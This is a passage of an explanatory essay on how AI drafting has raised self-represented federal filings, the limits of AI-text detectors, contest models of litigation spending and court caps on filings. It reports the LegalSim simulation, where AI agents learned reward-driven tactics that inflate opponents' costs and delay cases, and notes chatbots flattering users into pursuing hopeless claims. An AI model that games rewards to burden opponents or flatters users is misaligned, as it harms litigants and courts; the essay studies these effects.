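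Counting docket entries is a crude way to measure court workload. A sixty-page motion and a one-line notice each count once, so the figures would miss any growth in the length of filings, which is the easiest thing for AI to increase. Some entries, such as routine scheduling orders, take almost no time. Entries in self-represented cases probably take judges longer, because federal judges have to read those filings generously and look for a valid claim that the writer failed to express.

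### Why unfinished cases can mislead

Despite the extra activity, cases are taking no longer to finish. Case length is hard to measure because nobody knows how long unfinished cases will last. Suppose half of all cases end after six months and half after eighteen, for an average of a year. If a researcher's data stop in December 2025, only the six-month cases filed that spring will have ended, so courts will seem to have become twice as fast.

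Shah and Levy correct for this by giving every case the same amount of time. They choose a window of *W* days and drop every case filed less than *W* days before the data end. Then they calculate

share finished by day *t* = (remaining cases that ended within *t* days) ÷ (all remaining cases),

for any *t* up to *W*. In the example, a 180-day window would show that half the cases end within six months, whether people filed them in 2018 or 2025. The drawback is that a short window cannot show what happens to slow cases, while a long one excludes the newest filings, where AI should matter most. They used 180 days for the main results and repeated the analysis of durations with windows of 90 and 365 days.

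With this correction, the share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days has stayed in its pre-pandemic range. The courts are therefore closing about twice as many of these cases in the same time, over 4,000 a quarter by mid-2025 compared with about 2,000 before. The speed of cases with lawyers has hardly changed, so the extra work does not appear to have delayed other civil litigants.

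This is good evidence that the federal courts had not yet reached the limit of their adjudicative capacity, the amount of material judges and their staff can read and decide in a given time. It does not show how they coped, because court records would look the same whether staff worked longer hours or judges spent less time on each paper.

### Whether the new cases are weaker

Shah and Levy found little sign that claims have become worse on average, as they might if AI drafting brought in people who would not have sued before. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent. Judgments against the self-represented party fell from 19 to 13 percent, and judgments in their favour stayed below 1 percent.

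Cohen-Sasson reached a less favourable result by looking at the complaints themselves. The study covered 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a broad group of other cases based on federal statutes. It scored each one on three features of AI prose: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some people have always written like that, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase in high scores since ChatGPT's release. That increase amounted to 13.9 percent of the complaints that did not use a court's standard form.

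The flagged complaints looked more professional, with about 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others, yet they did worse in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others. About 48 percent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39 percent of the rest. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won three of the 47 judgments that clearly favoured one side, or 6.4 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for other plaintiffs. That last gap means little because the flagged group had so few such judgments.

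Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations. A federal complaint needs specific facts to survive a motion to dismiss, and a chatbot is better at supplying citations than at drawing out those facts, such as what a supervisor said on the day the plaintiff was fired. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker claims. And a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may persuade someone that a hopeless case is a good one. The study does not provide enough evidence to distinguish among these explanations.

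The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after AI, while Cohen-Sasson compared two groups of recent complaints. If 13.9 percent of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, they raise the overall rate by only about one point, which is too small a change for Shah and Levy to have detected in their totals.

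Cohen-Sasson's gap may be overstated, however. The study compared outcomes only in cases that had ended, without giving each case the same amount of time, and flagged complaints are on average more recent because AI use has been rising. Suppose half of all cases, flagged or not, are dismissed at six months and half settle at eighteen. If 60 percent of the flagged complaints and 30 percent of the others are less than eighteen months old, then among cases that have ended, dismissals will make up 71 percent of the flagged ones and 59 percent of the others. Timing alone would produce that 12-point gap. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the general problem and expects to re-estimate the figures once more cases have ended. Until then, the finding that AI-flagged complaints win no more often seems safer than the finding that judges dismiss more of them.

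### Whether AI is the cause

Shah and Levy find that the self-represented share was stable for almost twenty years and then rose, which they say is hard to explain if AI played no part. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Everyone with an internet connection got the same tools at the same time, so there is no similar group without AI to compare with.

Zhang and colleagues compared how the self-represented share changed in ordinary civil cases and in prisoners' petitions across the same 89 federal districts. Anything that affects a whole court in a given year, such as a new way of recording cases, affects both groups and cancels out. Relative to prisoners' petitions, the share in ordinary cases had risen by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. Allowing for an earlier upward drift reduced the 2025 figure to 5.7 points. All three researchers work for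 micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but the court findings do not use those tests.

Comparing prisoners with other litigants rules out explanations that lie inside the courts, but does much less to rule out changes in the lives of people outside prison. Prisoners already represented themselves in more than 90 percent of their cases, so that share had little room to rise. An event that drives people outside prison to sue, such as a wave of bad debts, may not affect prisoners at all.

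Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two such explanations. The first is that American household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their bills get sued and cannot afford lawyers. The second is that in 2025 the Trump administration cut back the federal agencies that used to bring consumer and civil rights cases on behalf of the public, which left individuals to sue for themselves.

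Economic hardship does not explain the rise in self-representation well. If debtors were being sued more often in federal court, the number of defendants without lawyers should have risen, but it fell. Hardship should also push people into forums where suing takes little writing. Zhang and colleagues found no rise in small-claims filings in California, where the complaint is a one-page form, and a fall in the self-represented share of Social Security appeals, where lawyers work for capped fees. The self-represented share rose in cases where the plaintiff has to draft something, such as civil rights cases, where it went from 26 to 38 percent.

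Politics may explain part of the rise in self-represented cases. Federal enforcement shrank in several fields, including civil rights, which could have given more people a reason to sue in the same year that chatbots gave many of them the means. The number of self-represented cases grew most in 2025, by about 10,000 compared with about 4,000 the year before. But politics cannot explain the whole rise, because the self-represented share had already grown by about three points in fiscal 2024, before the administration took office. AI probably accounts for much of the rise, since it fits both the timing and the pattern across case types, but nobody has measured how much.

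### What AI detectors can and cannot measure

Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 federal complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026. Because each year's sample was only 200 complaints, the share it would flag among all complaints from early 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent.

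The Georgetown Law response describes these as filings by self-represented people, but the sample also includes complaints by lawyers. The sample probably has too few filings by self-represented people, because it comes from a public archive that depends on uploads by users, who are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers.

*Detection Objection*, a paper by Stanford researchers on complaints in four state courts, showed how much estimates of AI-drafted filings depend on the detector. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that the narrow vocabulary and standard wording of legal writing give a detector less to go on. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California.

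The researchers built a benchmark, PhantomDocket, by combining a set of controls with filings from Charlotin's database of invented citations, which AI had certainly helped to write. Their method, ScoreMix, adjusts a detector's scores and estimates how many filings resemble the ones with invented citations more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. By that measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints that were AI-assisted rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and adds that the figures exclude debt-collection cases. Among self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026).

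If AI helped to write a share *p* of the complaints, a detector that catches a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest will flag *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of the total. Based on Shah and Levy's older complaints, *f* is about 0.1 percent and almost certainly below 1 percent, so false alarms do not explain most of their 18 percent figure. Georgetown Law's concern that detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language is fair, but it would explain the figures only if those false alarms had begun in 2023 and multiplied every year since.

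Old complaints can't be used to measure *s*, the fraction of AI text that a detector catches, because AI wrote none of them. Pangram missed less than 4 percent of AI text in the general tests that Shah and Levy cite. If it also catches nearly all AI text in legal documents, the true AI-drafted share in early 2026 was about 18 percent. If it catches only half, the share was about 36 percent. An estimate checked against pre-2023 documents is best read as a minimum. Without that check, an estimate could be almost any number, as the Santa Clara range shows.

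Changes in the share of filings flagged as AI-written are more reliable than the share itself, but only while detectors stay equally good at catching AI text. KQED quotes Stanford researchers warning that detection will get harder as companies train models to imitate human writing, so a future fall in the flagged share might mean only that AI text has become harder to detect.

Undetected AI use most weakens comparisons between flagged and unflagged complaints. If about 72 percent of self-represented plaintiffs use AI, most of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson left unflagged probably had some help from it. The study would then have compared people who pasted in a chatbot's text with people who used it more discreetly or edited the result. Careless plaintiffs may be easier to flag and more likely to have their cases dismissed. Santa Clara is in Silicon Valley and may be far ahead of other places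 in AI use, but the problem would remain at half that rate. The filing counts and docket entries don't depend on a detector, so the evidence on workload holds even if all the detection figures are wrong.

### A burden on courts, and a way into them

Shah and Levy describe the new cases mainly as a burden on courts. A court cannot turn cases away when it has too many, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. The cases also create work for opponents. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that lawyers for mortgage companies complain of invented citations and long-discredited arguments in a wave of suits by self-represented borrowers. A company has to pay someone to answer a bad complaint even if the judge later dismisses it.

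The Georgetown Law response objects that this blames people for using the only legal help they can afford. Before AI, many people with good claims never sued, because no lawyer would take a small case and they could not write a complaint themselves. The sales manager's claim is worth about $80,000 on average, and a lawyer working for a share of the winnings might well refuse it. If a chatbot helps her set out the dates and the supervisor's words in order, the court gets one more case of the kind it exists to decide.

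Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases in Vermont's federal court rose from about 45 a year before 2022 to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Almost all the new cases came from immigrants asking the court to make the immigration agency decide their long-delayed applications, some of which had been pending for two years or more. One applicant described the method on Reddit: have Microsoft's free chatbot draft the petition, then pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Each applicant had a specific grievance, and most could hardly have afforded ordinary legal fees to speed up a form. But they chose Vermont because its court was fast, so the increase fell on a small court.

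Nationally, the number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, so some 500 more people get something from their opponent each quarter. Dismissals rose by about 1,300 a quarter over the same period, or roughly five for every two additional settlements, which is about the same ratio as before. The settlements are the best evidence that some of the new plaintiffs had real claims, but they are weaker than they look, because a defendant may also pay a few thousand dollars to avoid the cost of discovery on a claim without merit.

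Most of the new plaintiffs do not seem to be habitual litigants. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared before, compared with 70 percent of the others. The new plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest people either. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the $405 filing fee, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, though the number with a waiver rose by about 30 percent because the total grew so much.

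*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell, who wrote the order in *Morgan v. V2X*, and many of her colleagues find that AI makes self-represented cases easier to handle, even if the surge adds to their work. That is plausible, because a typed complaint with numbered paragraphs takes less time to understand than ten handwritten pages. But with 158 percent more early entries, judges and their staff would have to spend about 61 percent less time on each one to keep their total time from rising.

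State courts hear more than 90 percent of American civil cases, and Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there because suing is cheaper and the rules are simpler, but the evidence is thin. Filings in state civil courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* quotes a researcher at the National Center for State Courts who said AI might be the reason. That is doubtful, because Pangram flagged only 1 percent of federal complaints in 2023. She added that debt collectors file many of these contract cases and could be using AI. A debt collector that automates its complaints can sue thousands of people at once, and it often wins because they never respond. Such cases would add few docket entries for judges, even though the defendants lose.

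All of these counts are American, and the effect may be smaller where the loser pays the winner's legal fees. In England, a claimant who files a weak case with a chatbot's help still risks having to pay those fees, so cheaper drafting removes only part of what keeps people out of court. English employment tribunals don't normally make the loser pay, so a dismissed worker who can draft a claim for free risks much less by filing it.

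## What happens when both sides use AI

Shah and Levy suggest that the rise in docket entries in cases run by lawyers may be the start of an arms race, in which each side does more work to keep up with the other and neither gains. If so, AI could make each motion and brief cheaper to produce without reducing the total cost of a lawsuit, and judges would have more to read.

### The arms-race argument

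Curl and colleagues distinguish the inputs to legal work (lawyers' time and software) from its outputs (motions, briefs and contracts) and from the outcomes clients pay for, such as a dismissal or a good settlement. They expect AI to lower the cost of outputs but doubt it will lower the cost of outcomes.

Curl and colleagues start from the premise that much legal work is valuable only relative to the other side's. If the sales manager's lawyer uses AI to find ten more decisions in her favour, her chances improve only until the company's lawyers find ten that favour the company. Curl and colleagues then suppose that both sides adopt the tools, which is reasonable for two companies that can buy the same software. Each side would then have to do more work to get the same result. For example, three motions at $10,000 each might become thirty at $1,000, and the client would still pay $30,000.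 Lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to resist the extra work.

The argument does not apply to legal work without an opponent, such as writing a will, so cheaper drafting should make wills cheaper. Curl and colleagues also accept that the race may reach a limit, because some legal questions are only so complicated and courts restrict the length of filings. Clients would then save money, and lawsuits could move only as fast as judges could decide them.

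### What digitisation did to the cost of discovery

Curl and colleagues conclude that productivity gains do not automatically make outcomes cheaper in an adversarial system. Their main evidence is that litigation stayed expensive after digitisation, which made documents easier to search but also multiplied them.

Curl and colleagues rely mostly on figures from business groups, including a survey in which large companies' average litigation costs rose by 74 percent between 2000 and 2008. Consumer prices rose by about 25 percent over those years, so the real increase was about 39 percent. Higher fees may explain part of that, since fees alone can raise a legal budget quickly. Partners' rates at large firms, for example, rose by more than 5 percent in both 2023 and 2024. The survey also has no comparison group of companies that stayed on paper, so it cannot show what digitisation caused, as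 Curl and colleagues acknowledge.

Surveys of more typical cases do not show the same rise. Engstrom and Gelbach cite a 1998 Federal Judicial Center study in which discovery made up half of litigation costs in cases that had any discovery. In the Center's 2009 survey, the median shares were 20 percent for plaintiffs and 27 percent for defendants. The two surveys may not be strictly comparable, but if digitisation had made discovery much more burdensome in ordinary cases, its share should have risen. In 2009 the share was about five percentage points higher in cases with electronic documents, although those cases may also have been larger.

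Word processors also made contracts easier to copy and extend. According to Curl and colleagues, merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016. They cite the legal scholar John Coates, who thinks the extra pages were a useful response to new legal risks. Longer documents may therefore be useful even if they cost more.

Engstrom and Gelbach point out that digitisation increased the volume of documents while the software for analysing them lagged behind. Documents became much cheaper to create, copy and store, but for most of that period a person still had to read them. Lawyers can now use AI to read as well as write, so digitisation is a poor guide to how two parties with AI will fare against each other. It is more relevant to a judge who still reads everything personally.

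### A contest over a fixed stake

Economists often study such races with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, in which rivals spend money to win a prize and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. In a lawsuit, let the stake be *V* dollars. The plaintiff produces *x* units of work and the defendant *y*, where a unit might be a short motion or a section of a brief, and each unit costs *c* dollars. The plaintiff wins with probability

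*x* / (*x* + *y*),

so her expected gain after costs is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*. One more unit raises her chance of winning by about *y*/(*x* + *y*)². She keeps adding units until the last one is worth only what it costs:

*Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*.

The defendant wants to avoid paying *V*, and by the same reasoning stops when *Vx*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*. Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*, which gives *V*/(4*x*) = *c*. Each side therefore produces

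*x* = *V*/(4*c*)

units and spends *cx* = *V*/4, whatever a unit costs. Cheaper units make each side want more of them, and the increase in quantity exactly cancels the fall in price. The table shows the results for a stake of $1 million.

| Situation | Plaintiff's units | Defendant's units | Each side spends | Plaintiff's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay $1,000 a unit | 250 | 250 | $250,000 | 50% |
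| Both pay $100 a unit | 2,500 | 2,500 | $250,000 | 50% |
| Only the plaintiff pays $100 | 826 | 83 | $83,000 | 91% |
| Both pay $100, with a limit of 250 units | 250 | 250 | $25,000 | 50% |

Each side does better by adopting a cheap AI tool, whether or not the other side does. The plaintiff expects to net $250,000 after costs if neither side has the tool, about $826,000 if only she has it, and about $8,000 if only the defendant has it. If both have it, she is back at $250,000. The parties keep the savings from the tool only if an outside limit restricts their output.

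The effect extends to cases that settle, because each side considers the cost of continuing to litigate when it bargains. If only the defendant had the cheap tool, the midpoint of the settlement range would fall from $500,000 to about $91,000, even if neither side did any of the work.

The model leaves out the judge's workload. If a judge takes half an hour to read and consider each unit, the two sides' 500 units take 250 hours. At the lower price, the parties spend the same amount but produce 5,000 units, which would take the judge 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work on one case.

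### When the merits count

Nothing in Tullock's formula depends on who is right. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed a version in which success depends on both the defendant's true degree of fault and the effort on each side. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, give the formula. If *F* is the defendant's fault, from 0 to 1, and *d* measures how decisive effort is, the plaintiff's chance is

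*Fx*ᵈ / (*Fx*ᵈ + (1 − *F*)*y*ᵈ).

When unit costs are equal and *d* is no greater than 1, the same method gives a result in which both sides produce the same amount and the plaintiff's chance of winning equals *F*. That meets Hirshleifer and Osborne's standard of justice, under which a plaintiff's success should match the defendant's fault. Each side spends *dF*(1 − *F*)*V*, which again does not depend on the unit cost. Spending is highest in close cases. When *d* is 1 and *V* is $1 million, each side spends $250,000 if the defendant is half at fault and $90,000 if the defendant is 90 percent at fault.

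Merit therefore reduces how much the parties spend, but cheaper tools do not reduce it further. Merit also only partly protects a party whose opponent alone has a cheaper tool. A plaintiff whose case deserves to win 10 percent of the time would win 53 percent of the time if her work cost a tenth as much as the defendant's and *d* were 1, or 26 percent if *d* were one half.

Much depends on what AI does to *d*, which nobody has measured. If software reliably finds the best arguments for both sides, extra effort should matter less and spending should fall. If judges with too little time start to be swayed by the number of points a party makes, effort should matter more.

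Osório and Luppi limit the value of effort differently, by assuming that an opponent can exploit the weak part of a party's arguments. If three-quarters of each side's arguments are sound, neither side's chance of winning can rise above 75 percent, however much it writes. Under their formula, each side would spend $125,000 instead of $250,000, and if only one party had the tenfold cheaper tool, it would win about 70 percent of the time instead of 91 percent.

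In their model, a loser-pays rule discourages weak suits but raises spending in the cases that reach trial, because more money depends on the result. If two-thirds of each side's arguments are sound, each side would spend about $83,000 when every party pays its own lawyers and $250,000 when the loser pays for both.

The claim that spending never falls assumes that each doubling of legal research yields the same number of new arguments. *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (Katz, 1988) models a judge who weighs each side's arguments, the merits and some random influences. Tullock's formula is a special case in which that assumption holds and the merits are even. Going from 250 to 2,500 units is a little over three doublings, so each side would have to find as many good arguments in the third doubling as in the first. That is plausible in an antitrust case with dozens of issues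 and experts. In the sales manager's case, the judge has to decide why the company dismissed her, and each side may have ten arguments worth making. Once a party has made them, cheaper work should save money.

Katz also found that extra work by one side does not always lead the other to do more, contrary to a common belief among lawyers. An additional argument matters most when a case is close. When the likely loser does more, the case becomes closer, so the likely winner does more too. When the likely winner does more, the case becomes less close and the likely loser cuts back. A company that expects to beat a weak claim might therefore do more work if the plaintiff uses a chatbot, while the plaintiff might give up sooner if the company uses AI.

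### When one side is short of money

In the basic contest each side spends $250,000, which few individuals can afford. A plaintiff with only $50,000 can produce 50 units at $1,000 each. The defendant's best reply is about 174 units, which leaves her a 22 percent chance of winning. If AI cuts the price to $100 a unit for both sides, she can produce 500 units, but the defendant now produces about 1,740 and her chance is still 22 percent. When both sides pay the same price per unit, their chances depend on how much money each spends, so cutting the price for both does not improve the poorer side's chances.

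If a court limits each side to 250 units, at $100 each, the plaintiff needs only $25,000 to match the defendant, and her chance of winning rises to 50 percent. A cheap tool helps her most when the court also stops the defendant from using the savings to write more.

The comparison is too pessimistic for some plaintiffs. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings can put up money the client lacks, and people who represent themselves spend mostly their own time. The model also leaves out the gain to people who could not write a complaint before AI and can now file a lawsuit.

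### Cheap writing and cheap reading

The contest model covers attempts to persuade a judge. Document warfare also works by making an opponent spend money, and AI helps the party under attack by making documents cheaper to read.

In the earlier settlement example, the defendant could lower the midpoint by $30,000 by threatening to spend $20,000 producing a million marginal pages, which would cost the plaintiff $80,000 to read. If the pages form 250,000 documents and a language model reads each one for 1.7 cents, the plaintiff's cost drops to about $4,250. The threat would then raise the midpoint by about $7,900, so the defendant would do better not to make it.

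Hiding a document among others also becomes harder. A tired human reviewer may skim past the important email on the ninth day, but software that reads one document at a time doesn't become less careful as it goes. Padding a production with newsletters and automatic notices should therefore achieve little, though padding it with documents similar to the important one could still work. In the Redgrave test, the software wrongly marked about 8 percent of non-responsive documents as responsive. At that rate, 250,000 non-responsive documents would leave about 20,000 for a person to check, or 400 hours of reading, unless a second pass with narrower instructions removed most of them. Companies now keep many near-duplicates, such as meeting transcripts and successive drafts of a letter, so they can bury documents this way without fabricating any.

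Engstrom and Gelbach expected technology-assisted review (TAR) to narrow the gap between the two sides' costs, because the producing party, usually the defendant, has to review everything it collects, while the requesting party reads only the documents that remain after that review. In one Tax Court case, an expert testified that predictive coding, a form of TAR, would reduce the cost of discovery from $500,000 to $80,000.

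One doubt about this prediction is that requesters can use the same tools, so the gap between the two sides' costs might not close. But if both sides' costs fell by the same proportion, the gap in dollars would still shrink, and that is the gap that affects the settlement. In the earlier example, unequal costs moved the midpoint $147,500 above the expected judgment. If both sides' costs fell by 90 percent, the midpoint would be $14,750 above it.

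They also worried that TAR would not be worth setting up in small cases, where some evidence suggests the gap between the parties' costs is widest. Generative AI has weakened that objection. Paying contract reviewers to read the sales manager's 20,000 messages would cost about $20,000. Using generative AI took 18 hours of attorney time in the opioid study, which would cost $7,200 at $400 an hour, plus a few hundred dollars for the model.

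The number of documents a company holds limits the work of discovery, and AI can read them all, even if judges approve broader searches as the price of review falls. Briefs and motions have no such limit, because the parties can always write more of them.

Opponents can also use AI to answer those papers cheaply. If it reduces the cost of answering a motion from $3,000 to $300, answering the company's 30 motions costs the sales manager's lawyer $9,000 instead of $90,000, and the motions put much less financial pressure on her side. The judge still has to consider about 90 papers, because each motion brings a response and usually a reply.

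Some parties benefit from the extra volume of documents. A defendant who will probably have to pay $200,000 gains about $10,000 for each year of delay if it can earn 5 percent on the money. A party with a weak case may also hope that the judge misses the decisive point, or gives up looking for it and lets the case go to a jury. But a judge who notices this tactic may trust that party less afterwards.

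Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. They expect judges to take longer over cases or delegate more to assistants. Many state courts have already faced high volumes of debt collection suits, which companies file in bulk. Some courts handed cases to assistants, and others ran what critics call "judgeless courtrooms" with loose standards of evidence. Adding judges would help, but Arbel calculates that even moving all the money for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by no more than 30 percent.

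### A simulated lawsuit between software agents

Researchers have also used software to search for abusive tactics. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a simplified lawsuit in which a plaintiff agent and a defendant agent take turns choosing among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, asking for sanctions or offering to settle. Coded rules determine what each move costs and which moves it blocks. For example, a defendant who files for bankruptcy stops motions and discovery for 60 steps. Each judge is represented by a set of probabilities. A permissive judge has a grant rate of 0.65 and a sanction tendency of 0.25, while a strict one has 0.35 and 0.70.

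Badhe compared four ways of choosing moves:

- A heuristic agent followed hand-written rules.
- A language-model agent asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for each move.
- A "contextual bandit" learned from experience which broad tactic to use, such as delay, and then asked GPT-4o for a move that fitted it.
- An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, played 300 practice cases against the heuristic agent.

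With settlements counted as half a win, the reinforcement-learning agent won 74 percent of the time, the bandit 57 percent, the language model 43 percent and the heuristic agent 25 percent. Badhe also gave each agent an "exploit score", which combined how far it raised its opponent's costs, how much it delayed the case, how hard it pushed for settlement with a weak claim, and whether it avoided sanctions. In one sequence, an agent kept alternating moderate document requests with settlement offers. Every step was permitted and stayed below the threshold for sanctions, but the other side's costs kept rising.

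The simulation is weak evidence that real litigation rewards such behaviour, because the design rewarded it directly. The reinforcement-learning agent gained 0.20 points for each unit of burden it added to its opponent and lost only 0.01 for each unit of its own cost or burden. A move that burdened the opponent by one unit therefore raised the agent's reward if it added less than twenty units to the agent's own cost or burden, even if it did nothing to help the agent win. The language model's instructions gave a bankruptcy filing made for delay as an example of a good move, and the bandit's list of tactics included burdening the opponent. A more informative test would reward agents only for the money they won or saved, less their own costs, and measure whether they still chose to burden each other.

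The heuristic agent had by far the highest exploit score as plaintiff, about 40, but the worst record. The reinforcement-learning agent's exploit score was about 1.3. This counts against the idea that pressure alone wins cases, at least in the simulation. But the ranking is unstable. A separate rating from all-against-all play put the reinforcement-learning agent level with the heuristic agent at the bottom, possibly because it had trained only against the heuristic agent.

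The reported averages do not support Badhe's conclusion that stricter sanctions reduced exploitation. The mean exploit score was 24.6 when the judge's sanction tendency was 0.10 and 25.7 when it was 0.90, with a wide margin of error around both. The simulated judge never learns or loses patience, so these results are weak evidence about whether real sanctions work. Badhe acknowledges that nobody has checked the results against real cases.

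### Whether AI narrows the gap between rich and poor litigants

Some legal scholars hope that AI will give ordinary people help closer to what companies buy. In the contest model, this happens if AI lowers the poorer side's cost per unit by more than the richer side's. Suppose that before AI the plaintiff paid $1,000 a unit and the company paid $100, which gave her a 9 percent chance of winning. If AI lowered her cost to $100 as well, her chance would rise to 50 percent. But each side would then spend $250,000 instead of $83,000, and she might be unable to afford that.

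AI could lower costs for small clients by reducing the time their lawyers spend finding clients and handling administration and bills. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which lawyers charged an average of $260 an hour but collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day. The lawyers spent much of the rest on these tasks. If software let such a lawyer collect payment for 3.2 hours a day, the lawyer could halve the hourly rate and earn the same. Large firms probably have less of this unpaid work to remove, so the saving would go mostly to clients of small firms.

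So far, more people are getting into court, but there is little evidence that they do better there. Cohen-Sasson therefore distinguishes between looking legally correct and being legally effective. Access has hardly widened in areas where lawsuits tend to be expensive and technical. In intellectual property, for example, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by only 0.1 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

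Skill with AI may matter as much as access to it. *Force Multiplier?*, by Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones, argues that AI "amplifies skill where skill exists and magnifies error where oversight fails". The three are a retired Florida judge, an employee of the review-software company Relativity and a practising litigator. They think training and supervision can narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users, but that it will widen if courts and law firms do nothing. The record on invented citations fits their view, since self-represented litigants and small firms account for most of the recorded cases. Better models make such errors rarer, which should help unskilled users most.

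Engstrom and Gelbach were optimistic about costs but expected legal technology to widen the information gap between parties. Predicting how a judge will rule requires thousands of past cases, and the federal courts charge for their records. Engstrom and Gelbach estimated that downloading three documents from each of 20,000 cases would cost about $90,000. A large company or a firm with many clients can spread that cost over many lawsuits, but a person with a single lawsuit cannot.

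The law may also keep effective tools from the people who need them most. Most states forbid anyone but a lawyer to apply the law to another person's situation, and it is unclear whether an AI tool that does so breaks these rules. More than 70 percent of the people whom debt collectors sue lose because they never respond. Curl and colleagues describe how Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in a check-box form responding to these suits. A federal judge held that the First Amendment protected the advice, but an appeals court set aside the order because the judge had applied the wrong test. An AI system could give the same help at almost no cost, but its provider would face the same legal risk.

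## How courts limit the papers they must read

Parties can use AI to answer each other's papers, but a judge still has to rule on what each paper asks for. Shah and Levy compare the courts with Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that closed to submissions in February 2023 after it received about five times the usual number, many of them written with AI. A federal court can't close to new filings as the magazine did, or hire more judges the way a magazine can hire more editors.

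### Why adjudicative capacity is nearly fixed

Congress sets the number of federal district judges, and the president and the Senate fill the seats. The last broad increase was in 1990. In December 2024 President Biden vetoed a bill that would have added 66 judgeships in stages. Federal courts also have to hear the cases brought within their jurisdiction. The Supreme Court wrote in 1821 that a court has no more right to decline such a case than to take one outside its jurisdiction, and it has since allowed only narrow exceptions.

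Judges must also be generous in interpreting filings from people without lawyers. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), an Illinois prisoner complained that officials had put him in solitary confinement, where sleeping on the floor aggravated an old foot injury. The lower courts dismissed his complaint, but the Supreme Court reversed because courts must hold a self-represented person's complaint to "less stringent standards" than one drafted by a lawyer.

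Courts read complaints leniently when the filer has no lawyer, but AI weakens the reason for doing so, since a chatbot's complaint can look much like a lawyer's. Still, an AI-drafted complaint may bury the useful facts in thirty pages of legal doctrine, and the judge has to search for them just as patiently. Courts could read AI-drafted complaints more strictly, but AI detectors are unreliable on legal writing, and litigants would be unlikely to admit using AI if it led to a stricter reading.

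In *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v. Gerber*, a self-represented man told Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal that he had used AI to prepare his submissions. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) quotes her October 2026 reply that judges are "a limited human resource" and cannot give an unlimited audience to people who file irrelevant AI-generated submissions. She added that judges will not always have time to explain at length why such an argument is baseless.

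Griffin was objecting to a wider pattern of long, aggressive and incomprehensible papers, and she only suspected that AI had written some of them. She did not accuse the man of inventing cases. Her solution saves the time spent on an explanation, but without one, a person can't tell whether the judge understood the argument. AI is also not the only cause of the shortage. A Vancouver lawyer told Mach that the courts there already had too few judges to hear each day's applications.

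### Page and motion limits

The federal appeals courts limit a party's main brief to 13,000 words, and many trial courts allow about 25 pages for a brief on a motion. AI makes these limits easy to meet because it can cut a 60-page draft to 25 pages in minutes. But page limits don't restrict how many papers a party can file. If a party files 30 motions with 25-page briefs, the judge receives 750 pages.

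Some courts limit motions. The federal court for northern Texas normally allows each party only one motion for summary judgment. Some judges elsewhere require a party to send a letter of a few pages asking permission before it files a motion, so the judge can discourage a weak motion without reading full briefs from both sides.

These limits hurt a party with many good arguments, who has to drop some and usually cannot raise them later on appeal. They also hurt self-represented people who don't know which of their points matter most. But a judge can raise the limit for a party who gives a good reason, and equal limits help the poorer side by stopping the richer one from using the money it saves to file more pages.

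### Filing fees and making the loser pay

The $405 fee for a federal civil case is about twice the median fee in state courts, according to Shah and Levy. The fee is the same however many filings the case produces. New York's main state trial court also charges $45 for each motion. The company would pay $1,350 for its 30 motions, which it would hardly notice. A fee high enough to stop the company would stop most individuals. Courts can waive fees for people who cannot afford them, but a waiver also removes the deterrent. Fees fall hardest on people who earn slightly too much for a waiver.

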